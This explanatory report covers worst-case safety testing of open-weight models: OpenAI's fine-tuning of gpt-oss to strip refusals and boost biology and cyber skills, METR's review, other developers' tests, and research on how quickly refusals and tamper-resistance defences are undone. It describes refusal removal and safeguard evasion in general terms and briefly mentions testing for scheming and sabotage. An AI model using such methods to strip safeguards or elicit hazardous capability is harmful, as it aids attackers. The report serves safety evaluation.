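OpenAI compared the fine-tuned models with its closed model o3 and, in biology, with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High threshold, so it served as a reference point. A helpful-only version of o3 represented what an attacker might get from a closed service by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. OpenAI did not fine-tune the Chinese models, which affects how fair the comparison is.

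### Removing the refusals

To remove refusals, OpenAI gave the model a further round of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate on those prompts fell to nearly 0%, while its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, stayed about the same.

Removing the refusals did little damage to the model, so the refusals offered almost no protection against people determined to get rid of them. In the biology results that Papernotes transcribed, the score on one test of laboratory protocols fell from 26.5 to 22.5, but that test has 108 questions, so the drop is only about four questions. On a similar test the score rose slightly, from 23.0 to 23.7.

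OpenAI already used this procedure to make helpful-only versions of its closed models, including ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025. The equivalent step is easier for an outsider than anything else in the study, and earlier researchers had done it to other open-weight models with simpler methods. The biology and cybersecurity experiments both went beyond this step.

### Biology

For the biology version, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, because OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing substantially raises scores on tests of biological risk. They also trained it on biology questions from public and in-house collections. In early experiments, the model had trailed human experts most in debugging laboratory protocols, so they created more exercises for that skill. They published only a high-level description and kept the fine-tuned weights private.

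They then used four internal tests. Most of the questions are harmless stand-ins for the difficult steps in making a biological weapon.

- The tacit-knowledge test has multiple-choice questions about practical matters that are obscure to anyone outside the field. The most common answer among a panel of experts was right 80% of the time.
- The long-form threat questions, which the released model refused, cover five stages from the first idea to release. An AI grader marks the answers against a detailed rubric.
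- ProtocolQA takes published laboratory procedures, introduces a serious error into each, describes the failed result and asks for the fix. OpenAI gave it to 19 scientists with PhDs. Their median score was 42%, and OpenAI used 54% as its main expert benchmark.
- TroubleshootingBench, new for this study, is similar but uses 52 procedures that scientists had carried out themselves and that are not available online. Twelve experts took it, and the 80th-percentile score was 36.4%.

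The table gives the percentages that Papernotes read from the charts. The only models in it that could browse the web were o3 and the gpt-oss versions marked as browsing.

| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long-form threat questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b before fine-tuning | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
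| Refusals removed, browsing, extra biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, helpful-only, browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Expert benchmark | 80 | 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The fully fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on every test except tacit knowledge, where Wallace and colleagues put it one point ahead. The transcribed values instead put o3 ahead by 1.2 points. o3 also leads in OpenAI's model card, for which the company tested the release version of gpt-oss rather than the near-final one used in the study. Either way, the two models were practically level on tacit knowledge and the long-form questions. o3 was clearly better at fixing protocols, by 11 points on ProtocolQA and 6.5 on TroubleshootingBench, but even o3 did not match the experts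 there.

Most of the gains came from the simplest steps. Removing the refusals accounted for 62.5 of the 71.5 points gained on the long-form questions, and browsing accounted for nearly all of the improvement in tacit knowledge. The extra biology training then added between 0.3 and 4.6 points, depending on the test. A much less capable attacker with a good search tool and a copy of gpt-oss with its refusals removed might therefore have achieved most of the gains in OpenAI's worst case. The extra training may also have added little because it was not very good. Wallace and colleagues described their data as relatively small in scale and incomplete in the skills it covered.

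The researchers also tried majority voting, in which the model answers the same question many times and the most common answer is used, but it did not help.

### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio ran four tests of its own on the fine-tuned model. The study used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, as its version of that model with browsing. Wallace and colleagues reported that the worst-case versions of gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing, but the values that Papernotes transcribed are less uniform.

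| SecureBio test | gpt-oss, fully fine-tuned | DeepSeek R1 with browsing | o3, helpful-only, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 36.4 | 44.8 | not given |
| Work with human pathogens | 53.6 | 50.6 | 49.0 |
| Molecular biology methods | 48.8 | 44.3 | 47.5 |
| Rare expert knowledge | 47.9 | 43.1 | 54.8 |

gpt-oss led by 3 to 5 points on three of the four tests but was 8.4 points behind on virology, so its average lead across all four was about one point. Virology was also the only test on which browsing made gpt-oss worse. Without browsing or the extra biology training, it scored 42.2, and an attacker could leave both out. The tests are also small. The virology set has 101 questions, so a score of about 40% has a standard error of roughly five points, and the test of rare knowledge has only 70 questions.

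The comparison with o3 matters more for the release decision. On OpenAI's internal tests, gpt-oss mostly scored below o3. It scored above o3 on two of the three SecureBio tests for which both scores are available. According to OpenAI's model card, SecureBio's wider assessment, which included design tasks and manual probing by experts, still placed the fine-tuned model below o3 in reliability and depth. "Roughly o3's level of knowledge, with weaker practical troubleshooting" is probably a fairer summary of the biology results than "below o3".

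### The check on halved biology data

As a precaution, OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the text for gpt-oss's initial training and cut several biology-related datasets to about half their usual size. If that had left gpt-oss unusually weak in biology, an attacker might be able to undo the precaution by training the model on the missing text. The fine-tuning experiment would then have underestimated the danger, because reinforcement learning mostly improves how a model uses information it has already learned.

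The researchers compared gpt-oss, whose biology data had been halved, with o4-mini, which had no such reduction but performs about as well on general tests such as GPQA. They removed o4-mini's refusals with the same training mixture and ran both models on the biology tests. They expected o4-mini to do better, but gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict.

This is somewhat reassuring, because an attacker who restored the missing half would probably not gain much quickly. It also means that the halving had added little safety. Neither conclusion is firm, because the comparison involves two different models, and some other difference between them could have hidden the halving's effect. The comparison also covers only the halving, not the separate filter for hazardous material. Wallace and colleagues listed restoring the filtered documents as a way an attacker might do better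 than they had.

### Cybersecurity

For the cybersecurity version, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find a hidden piece of text. The model could use a command line, standard security tools and a web browser, but OpenAI blocked websites with published solutions. It kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. A challenge counted as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded.

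Fine-tuning raised gpt-oss's score on professional challenges slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and left it 3 percentage points below o3's. The model card describes the two as comparable.

OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model has to plan and carry out an entire attack. It rated four easy and one medium. No model, including o3, completed any of them unaided in 30 trials each. Wallace and colleagues indicate some successes when the model received hints, whereas the model card reports none even then. Because every model scored zero unaided, those results cannot show which model is more dangerous or whether fine-tuning brought one closer to success. They do suggest that all of the models lacked skills needed for an autonomous attack, especially since the ranges are simpler than a real company's network.

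Removing refusals and letting the model browse, the two steps that had helped most in biology, were of little use here. gpt-oss had never refused any of the cyber tests. It declined about four in five of Reflection's harmful cyber requests, but a competition puzzle looks like legitimate practice. The fine-tuned model could browse, but in 74% of its attempts it never tried to, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge.

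The researchers also tried other forms of elicitation. They trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, and they had it propose several next steps at each point and choose the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points, and none would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

They also estimated how much an attacker could gain by simply trying again. If every attempt were independent and succeeded with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. But a model often fails repeatedly for the same reason, so they fitted a modified formula:

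pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here pass@k is the percentage of challenges solved within k attempts, and α adjusts for similarity between attempts, which are independent when α is 1. The researchers estimated from the fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. If α were 0.5, that many attempts would be equivalent to only about 19 independent ones. The researchers thought 367 attempts might be feasible for a well-funded group that searches open-source code for flaws on its own machines, where failures use only computing time. Against a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably expose the attacker.

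The cybersecurity results are the most out of date. gpt-oss failed largely because it was a mediocre agent, and agents have since become much better. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability so far, with the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2, the open model that Hugging Face turned to in July, has since matched Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026, on a set of 70 AISI tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The small gain gpt-oss got from cyber fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of how much a stronger open model would gain.

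### Two questions before release

OpenAI used these results to assess whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to the High threshold and whether its release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. The answers can differ because a model below High could still be better at biology than any other open model, while one that reaches High could do so after other open models already have.

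OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed the tests, concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after fine-tuning with the company's best methods. In biology, the evidence was mixed. The fine-tuned model far exceeded the expert estimate on long-form threat questions. On tacit knowledge, it beat the 63% score of an 80th-percentile expert but did not beat the experts' collective score of 80%. It fell well short only on the two protocol tests. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the view that a novice's main obstacle is getting experiments to work, and that a model that cannot reliably debug experiments does not remove that obstacle. OpenAI also pointed out that gpt-oss handles only text, which limits its use in a laboratory, where much of the evidence is visual.

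Outside reviewers recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the threshold assessment because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it gave a unique safety signal and that removing it would leave a major gap.

A second argument is that if o3 is below High and gpt-oss is weaker than o3, then gpt-oss is below High too. This holds for protocol debugging but is weaker for SecureBio's knowledge tests, where the two models were about equal. o3 was also not far below High, since OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025, weeks before the gpt-oss release.

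OpenAI judged every model it had evaluated to be well below High in cybersecurity, and nothing it did to gpt-oss changed that judgment.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models on biology but not on cybersecurity. It began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as the main open competitor, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out during the work. SecureBio had already finished its tests by then, and had found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally stronger than R1-0528. OpenAI concluded that Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. If OpenAI had finished a month or two earlier, the same model would have looked like a bigger advance over existing open models.

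The closest match to how OpenAI tested the Chinese models is gpt-oss without browsing. In that setting, at least one open rival performed at or near the level of the original gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. The least reassuring result came from TroubleshootingBench, a protocol-debugging test that OpenAI added after outside reviewers asked for better evidence on that skill. Both the original and the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat all three rivals on it by a statistically significant margin. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability, but they did not think it advanced the frontier substantially.

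General rankings at the time suggest that gpt-oss was not the strongest open model. Willison (2025) quoted the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which placed gpt-oss-120b behind DeepSeek R1-0528 and Qwen3 235B in overall intelligence, though it was much smaller than either. Wallace and colleagues noted that their scores leave out ease of use. A slightly weaker model that is far cheaper to run may be more useful to an attacker with modest equipment.

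Wallace and colleagues wrote that their findings "contributed to" OpenAI's decision on whether to release the weights. OpenAI also considers threat models and available safeguards in such decisions. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) covered the testing method and did not evaluate the merits of releasing the weights. When *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, its abstract no longer mentioned the release decision and ended instead with the belief that the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss "is limited".

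Both answers could also change as models improve. Wallace and colleagues warned that if each developer checks only whether its model is a large step beyond the last one, open models could pass High through a series of small steps without anyone objecting. They expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and wrote that safe releases would then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks.

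OpenAI relied on this result again when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content, without repeating the worst-case study. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, the earlier estimate still applied because the new models were not trained on additional biological or cybersecurity data. This reasoning is sound for these models, since an attacker who starts from them gains little beyond what gpt-oss already offered. A successor with new knowledge or stronger general abilities would need its own worst-case test.

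## How much does a passed test show?

OpenAI let outsiders criticise its fine-tuning method while there was still time to change it. One of them was METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It published an account of its review in October 2025, two months after the release.

### METR's review

OpenAI sent METR and other reviewers an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from o4-mini, the closed model on which it first tried the method. The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask for clarification. METR therefore based its recommendations on results from o4-mini rather than gpt-oss, and followed them up by reading OpenAI's published paper on gpt-oss.

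OpenAI also required each recommendation to concern elicitation or additional tests, bear on catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. These limits kept the advice practical but ruled out slow kinds of evidence, such as a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without a model's help. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR wrote that this process did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

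METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. By its own count, OpenAI implemented five of the urgent ones:

- OpenAI corrected ProtocolQA, the test of debugging laboratory procedures, because an earlier version had overestimated performance. It then retested all the models.
- It added training exercises that resembled ProtocolQA, using procedures into which o3 had inserted errors.
- It showed how scores change when a model uses more computation to answer, though for only one test. METR had asked for this in both biology and cybersecurity.
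- It stated what computing power, expertise and data it assumed an attacker would have.
- It reported results for a version with only the refusals removed, which helps to separate refusing from being unable to answer.

METR judged that OpenAI had only partly met the sixth urgent request, which was for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI adopted three of the 11 less urgent recommendations, and only one of the five that called for further tests. It gave METR its reasons for declining the rest. OpenAI counts nine adopted recommendations and METR counts eight, perhaps because OpenAI included the one it had partly met.

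OpenAI asked METR only whether it had explained its thresholds clearly and gathered the evidence properly, not whether the thresholds were set at the right level. METR also did not assess gpt-oss's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

### An undisclosed threshold

METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA because o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on the other three of OpenAI's four biology tests. A model's ProtocolQA score could therefore determine whether it counts as High. But OpenAI has not published which baselines a model would have to beat, or how many. It told METR that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR raised the point again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

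Outsiders can see that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 28.2% on ProtocolQA, but not what score would have stopped its release. This may not matter much for gpt-oss, because its score is well below the expert benchmark of 54%. With 108 questions, the standard error is about four points, so chance does not explain the gap. But if a later model scored 50%, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether it had passed.

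One argument for leaving room for judgement is that if OpenAI had committed to a threshold score on the uncorrected ProtocolQA, a flaw in the test could have decided the outcome. METR accepts that fixed thresholds are awkward when a developer adds new tests. As a compromise, it proposes that developers update their thresholds regularly but show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests. Developers could then still use judgement, but it would be much harder to move a threshold after seeing a score.

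### Rivals without the same training

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but tested the Chinese open models as released. An attacker could fine-tune those too, so the comparison overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to its rivals. It therefore errs on the side of caution about whether the release added to what open models could already do. If OpenAI had fine-tuned Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 in the same way, they would probably have scored higher, and any lead gpt-oss had would have shrunk.

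This does not explain gpt-oss's lead on TroubleshootingBench, the other protocol-debugging test. Fine-tuning raised gpt-oss's score there by 2.7 points, and the best Chinese model would have needed to gain 7.3 points to match the fine-tuned score. gpt-oss probably did give users of open-weight models slightly better protocol debugging.

The unequal treatment also does not affect whether gpt-oss reached High, because that threshold does not depend on how other models score. It means OpenAI's figures probably understate how dangerous existing open models were.

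### Benchmarks and real attacks

Developers cannot have someone make a biological weapon to check whether a model helps, so they use substitute tasks. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from Thinking Machines, the company behind Inkling, calls safety testing "an imperfect but essential proxy" for what a model can do in dangerous fields.

A substitute test is most informative when it is easier than the real task and the model fails it, as happened in OpenAI's tests on simulated networks. A pass is harder to interpret, because a model that answers multiple-choice questions about virology might still be unable to guide a novice through months of laboratory work.

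Newer models fail these tests less often. Muse Glimmer, which fits on a single consumer graphics card, scored 80.2% on the version of ProtocolQA that Meta uses. That score is almost certainly not comparable with gpt-oss's 28.2%, because the two companies appear to use different forms of the test. But when small models score that high, developers can no longer use Meta's version to argue that a model is safe because it cannot debug an experiment. They have to use harder tests or trials with people to show that some other obstacle remains.

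The same thing has happened to tests of refusals. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that recent models score so well on the company's standard set of disallowed requests that the set no longer gives a useful signal. OpenAI had built a harder set from longer, less straightforward conversations.

### More time and better tools

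A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the testers drew out its full ability. In August 2025, OpenAI's in-house reinforcement learning system gave it an advantage over almost any attacker. Public tools have since improved. PyTorch's tools for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open, for example, support reinforcement learning as well as the simpler method of training a model to imitate examples. An attacker still needs the hardware, the data and well-designed tasks, but no longer has to build the training system.

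OpenAI ran its tests on a release schedule and with a fairly small set of biology data. An attacker can keep working on the same weights for years, using data and methods that did not exist at the time. The attacker also does not have to do all the work alone. METR gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and publishes the result, which other people then build on. METR's review did not cover this case, because it involves more resources than OpenAI assumed an attacker would have.

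This problem is partly offset because better open models usually exist by the time better methods do, and an attacker would use the new methods on those models. Few attackers would spend a large budget on gpt-oss in late 2026, when Kimi K3 is a free download. The passage of time therefore weakens the finding that gpt-oss stays below High more than the finding that it added little to what open models already offered. This reasoning is much weaker for a release that leads all other open models, because attackers would have no better open model to switch to.

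A developer could repeat its tests on the published weights every year or so. It could not withdraw the model if the results got worse, but it could warn people, and it would learn how quickly such results go out of date. Thinking Machines points out that a model too risky to publish today may also become less risky as defences improve, which would strengthen the case for publishing it.

### Harms outside the tests

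OpenAI's framework puts chemical and biological threats in one category, but Wallace and colleagues concentrated on biology, and a model can be good at one subject and not the other. On Meta's tests of hazardous knowledge, Muse Glimmer scored slightly higher than Google's Gemma 4 in biology (86.5% to 85.9%) but well below it in chemistry (75.2% to 80.5%).

For fraud, harassment, encouragement of self-harm and sexual abuse material, OpenAI's evidence is mostly the released model's refusal rates, which do not apply to a variant whose refusals have been removed. Worst-case fine-tuning would probably add little evidence here, because language models have been able to write threatening messages and scam emails for years. Refusals are the main protection, so it would be more useful to measure how easily people can remove them.

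Thinking Machines tested Inkling for a wider range of harms. It gave four outside organisations early access:

- Scale AI looked for general violations of the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested how it treats vulnerable users, including in conversations about suicide and eating disorders, and covered child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
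- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model can tell when it is being tested.

### What other developers tested

*Beyond the Binary* (February 2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, reports that safety practices differ widely between developers and that there are no commonly adopted standards. Inkling and Muse Glimmer were released later, and their tests have little in common.

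Thinking Machines fine-tuned variants of Inkling and the lighter Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then ran them on its tests of dangerous knowledge and skills. It said it aimed to elicit "worst-case capabilities", but making these helpful-only variants corresponds to the first and easiest step in OpenAI's study. The company does not report any training to make the models better at biology or hacking. Extra biology training brought only small gains for gpt-oss, so it might have raised Inkling's scores by only a few points, though Inkling is a different model.

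Thinking Machines concluded that the variants offered no new help with these weapons or with cyberattacks, and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. It gave no scores and did not name the models it used for comparison. It acknowledged that staying behind the most dangerous open model is "important but not sufficient", and said it had also considered whether Inkling's accessibility, ease of customisation, or ability to handle images and audio would make harmful capability easier to use. Image and audio handling matters because OpenAI had counted gpt-oss's restriction to text as a limit on its use in a laboratory. Thinking Machines' multimodal test paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. This is a good way to check whether a model refuses the right requests, but it is less useful for checking whether the model can diagnose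 a failed experiment from a photograph.

According to Thinking Machines, the outside testers found neither capabilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond existing open-weight models nor, "where relevant", safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have. Matching existing open models' safeguards is a low standard for a model meant as a safer alternative, because the weakness of those safeguards is the reason for wanting an alternative. In Reflection's later comparison, Inkling was barely stricter than Kimi K3 about biological weapons.

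Meta's framework for severe risks did not require an assessment of Muse Glimmer, because Glimmer is generally less capable than Muse Spark and so does not count as "Frontier AI". The company's safety staff assessed it anyway "as a matter of prudence". Meta's model card on Hugging Face, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, gives results on six chemistry and biology tests. The table shows these results, in percentages, alongside the closed Muse Spark's scores from Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*.

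| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 41.5 | 50.6 | 45.9 | 58.9 | 54.4 |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 52.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 59.6 | 55.7 |
| Virology (VCT) | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 | 49.7 |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP) | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge (WMDP) | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 | 85.6 |
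| Protocol debugging (ProtocolQA) | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 | 87.3 |

Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats because it was about as capable as models of its size and less capable than larger open ones. The scores support that comparison, since Glimmer led its size class on two tests, came last on one, and trailed Kimi K3 on all six. But if the tested version could still refuse requests, some of its scores may be too low.

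A model weaker than Kimi K3 may still be dangerous. Kimi K3 beat Muse Spark on three of the six tests, and Meta had judged that Muse Spark without safeguards probably reached "high risk" in this field. A developer that only checks whether its model trails the best open one could be comparing it with a model that is already dangerous. Besides making this comparison, Meta ran Glimmer on its tests of the bottlenecks that would stop real attackers, and rated it "moderate or lower" there too.

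The card describes two rounds of training to make Glimmer safer, but no fine-tuning for harm and no outside review. In its preparedness report on an earlier open release, Code World Model, Meta said it left out such fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That is a weak reason, since such a user can download someone else's stripped variant. The card also offers Glimmer's full-precision weights "for fine-tuning and research".

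Meta did not test Glimmer for cybersecurity or loss of control. It inferred the ratings from those of Muse Spark, which had received "moderate or lower" in both, because Glimmer is broadly weaker. In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, the cyber tests included capture-the-flag challenges, more complex real-world ones and social engineering. The inference is reasonable if Muse Spark's ratings reflected what the model can do, but not if they relied on protections around the closed service, which Glimmer's users do not have.

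Meta reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" for the much larger Muse Spark Open after additional safety training. The model card, quoted by Lambert (2026) in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, says this training was meant to make the model more robust "as a standalone model without system guardrails". Such training does not reduce what the model can do once someone removes its safeguards. Lambert ranks the model's general ability below that of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, a newer version of the model Hugging Face had used. A comparison with models that are already open would therefore probably favour release, as it did for Glimmer.

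OpenAI applied its worst-case estimate of gpt-oss's capabilities to gpt-oss-safeguard, the content-classification models it released twelve weeks later, but it tested refusals again. It ran the new tests because anyone who downloads the models can use them for chat, although OpenAI does not recommend this. It found them "generally" on par with gpt-oss, with minor declines in some categories. On the harder set of disallowed requests, however, both sizes did worse than the original in nine of 11 categories. The larger model's rate of safe answers fell from 95.0% to 86.4% for users who express an intent to harm themselves, and the smaller one's fell from 74.4% to 65.7% for requests about violent crime. The refusal results for gpt-oss therefore did not hold for the new models, even though the new training was for a harmless purpose.

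| Release | Fine-tuning for harm | Outside review | Comparison models | Published numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Refusals removed, then training in biology and cybersecurity | METR and others reviewed the method; SecureBio ran biology tests | o3; in biology also DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking | Biology and cybersecurity scores |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, October 2025 | No new study; OpenAI applied the gpt-oss result | None reported | gpt-oss | Refusal and jailbreak scores; no new biology or cybersecurity scores |
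| Inkling and Inkling-Small, July 2026 | Refusals removed | Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI and Apollo Research | Existing open-weight models, not named | None in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* |
| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | None described in the model card | None described in the model card | Gemma 4, Qwen3.6 and Kimi K3; Muse Spark for the inferred ratings | Six chemistry and biology scores |

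## How long do built-in safeguards last once the weights are public?

Pre-release tests measure how safe a model is at release. How safe it remains depends on how well its built-in safeguards withstand further training. That depends mainly on whether the model learned dangerous material but refuses to share it, or never learned it.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, the long first stage of its training, and learns to refuse only later. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes the later stages as bringing out abilities that pre-training has already put there. A model that declines questions about pathogens therefore still contains whatever it learned about them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into how models work internally, cites earlier work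 that called safety training a "wrapper" around abilities that remain. OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals with little loss of general ability, which fits this description.

An attacker can remove a model's refusals with a little training, because the model already has the knowledge it was refusing to share. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that hostile fine-tuning has consistently undone safety training within dozens of steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights based on a small batch of examples. The same goes for "unlearning" methods, which try to erase knowledge from a finished model.

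If the model never learned the material, it will still lack that knowledge after its refusals are removed. The attacker then has to find the material and train the model on it.

### How common stripped variants are

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted 3,471 original variants with safeguards removed that were published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, plus 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers. The rate rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338 after an automated tool appeared in late 2025. One account covered 72 model families in 79 days, so a popular new model is unlikely to go long before someone publishes a version without its safeguards.

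The variants are very hard to withdraw because the copies are in other people's accounts, in several file formats, and in separate download libraries such as Ollama's, a popular program for running models at home. One account that made 11% of the copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but removing an account or an original doesn't remove the copies elsewhere.

People seem to remove the safeguards from whichever models are popular, wherever they come from, and good refusals do not prevent this. 10a Labs traced 57% of the modified models to Western families and 38% to Chinese ones. Llama accounted for about half of the Western share, despite its trained refusals. Chinese models made up only 1% of new entries in early 2024 but have made up roughly half since spring 2025, mostly because Alibaba's Qwen became so widely used.

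### Training meant to resist tampering

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals harder to remove, and they often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best of these defences last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to settle such disagreements with a common test. They ran nine kinds of tampering attack on 21 open-weight models, searching many settings for each pairing of attack and model, as a serious attacker would. They scored each model's answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly it complied. They counted only attacks that preserved at least 90% of the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, because a model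 that complies with everything but has lost its abilities is little use to an attacker.

Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Greater size did not help in the few larger models tested. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.93 after light fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B with built-in defences against tampering. The most effective defence, TAR, simulates attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them. It lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model's MMLU-Pro score fell from about 0.45 to 0.18 before anyone attacked it. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences themselves. Two of them left the Llama models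 too damaged for a developer to publish, with MMLU-Pro scores of 0.07 to 0.09, no better than guessing on a test with ten options per question, and the models still complied with harmful requests after an attack.

The defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. With careful tuning, one called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. A defence that survives only mild training won't stop a determined attacker, but it might still help companies that adapt a model to their own paperwork, provided it doesn't reduce the model's abilities much. These companies can accidentally make a model less safe, because fine-tuning on entirely harmless data also weakens refusals.

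### *Deep Ignorance*

Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data has worked better than adding safeguards afterward. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026, first released in summer 2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, explained the motive in a blog post also titled *Deep Ignorance*. It considers suppressing knowledge after training plausible only where people reach the model through an interface that the developer monitors.

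The filter has two stages. First, a simple program checks each document against a list of technical terms, which the researchers compiled by running a language model over 24,453 relevant papers. About 92% of the main training text passes this check. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then identifies which of the flagged documents to discard. It can distinguish a protocol for working with a pathogen from a poster advising people to cover their coughs. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

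They tested a strong filter and a weak one. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which cut 8.4% of the main training text and 9.4% of the higher-quality text used at the end of training. The weak filter treated the main text the same way, but it used the classifier to decide which flagged documents to keep in the higher-quality text, and kept nearly half of them.

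O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is close to bioweapons work but harmless in itself. Models can sometimes pick the right option without knowing the subject, so the researchers also used a version that does not show the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology.

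They then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text the filter had removed, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or word fragments). The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. The best defences added after pre-training had failed more than ten times sooner. Harmless fine-tuning quickly disabled those other defences but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. This gives filtering a considerable advantage over refusals for a company that adapts a model in good faith.

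#### What filtering cannot cover

Filtering training data only works for harms that require specific knowledge. A model can write abuse or try to help with a crime without any rare facts, and attempts to prevent this by filtering out toxic text have not produced lasting safeguards. Some models trained on filtered text were even easier to manipulate, possibly because a model needs examples of harmful behaviour in its training data to recognise it.

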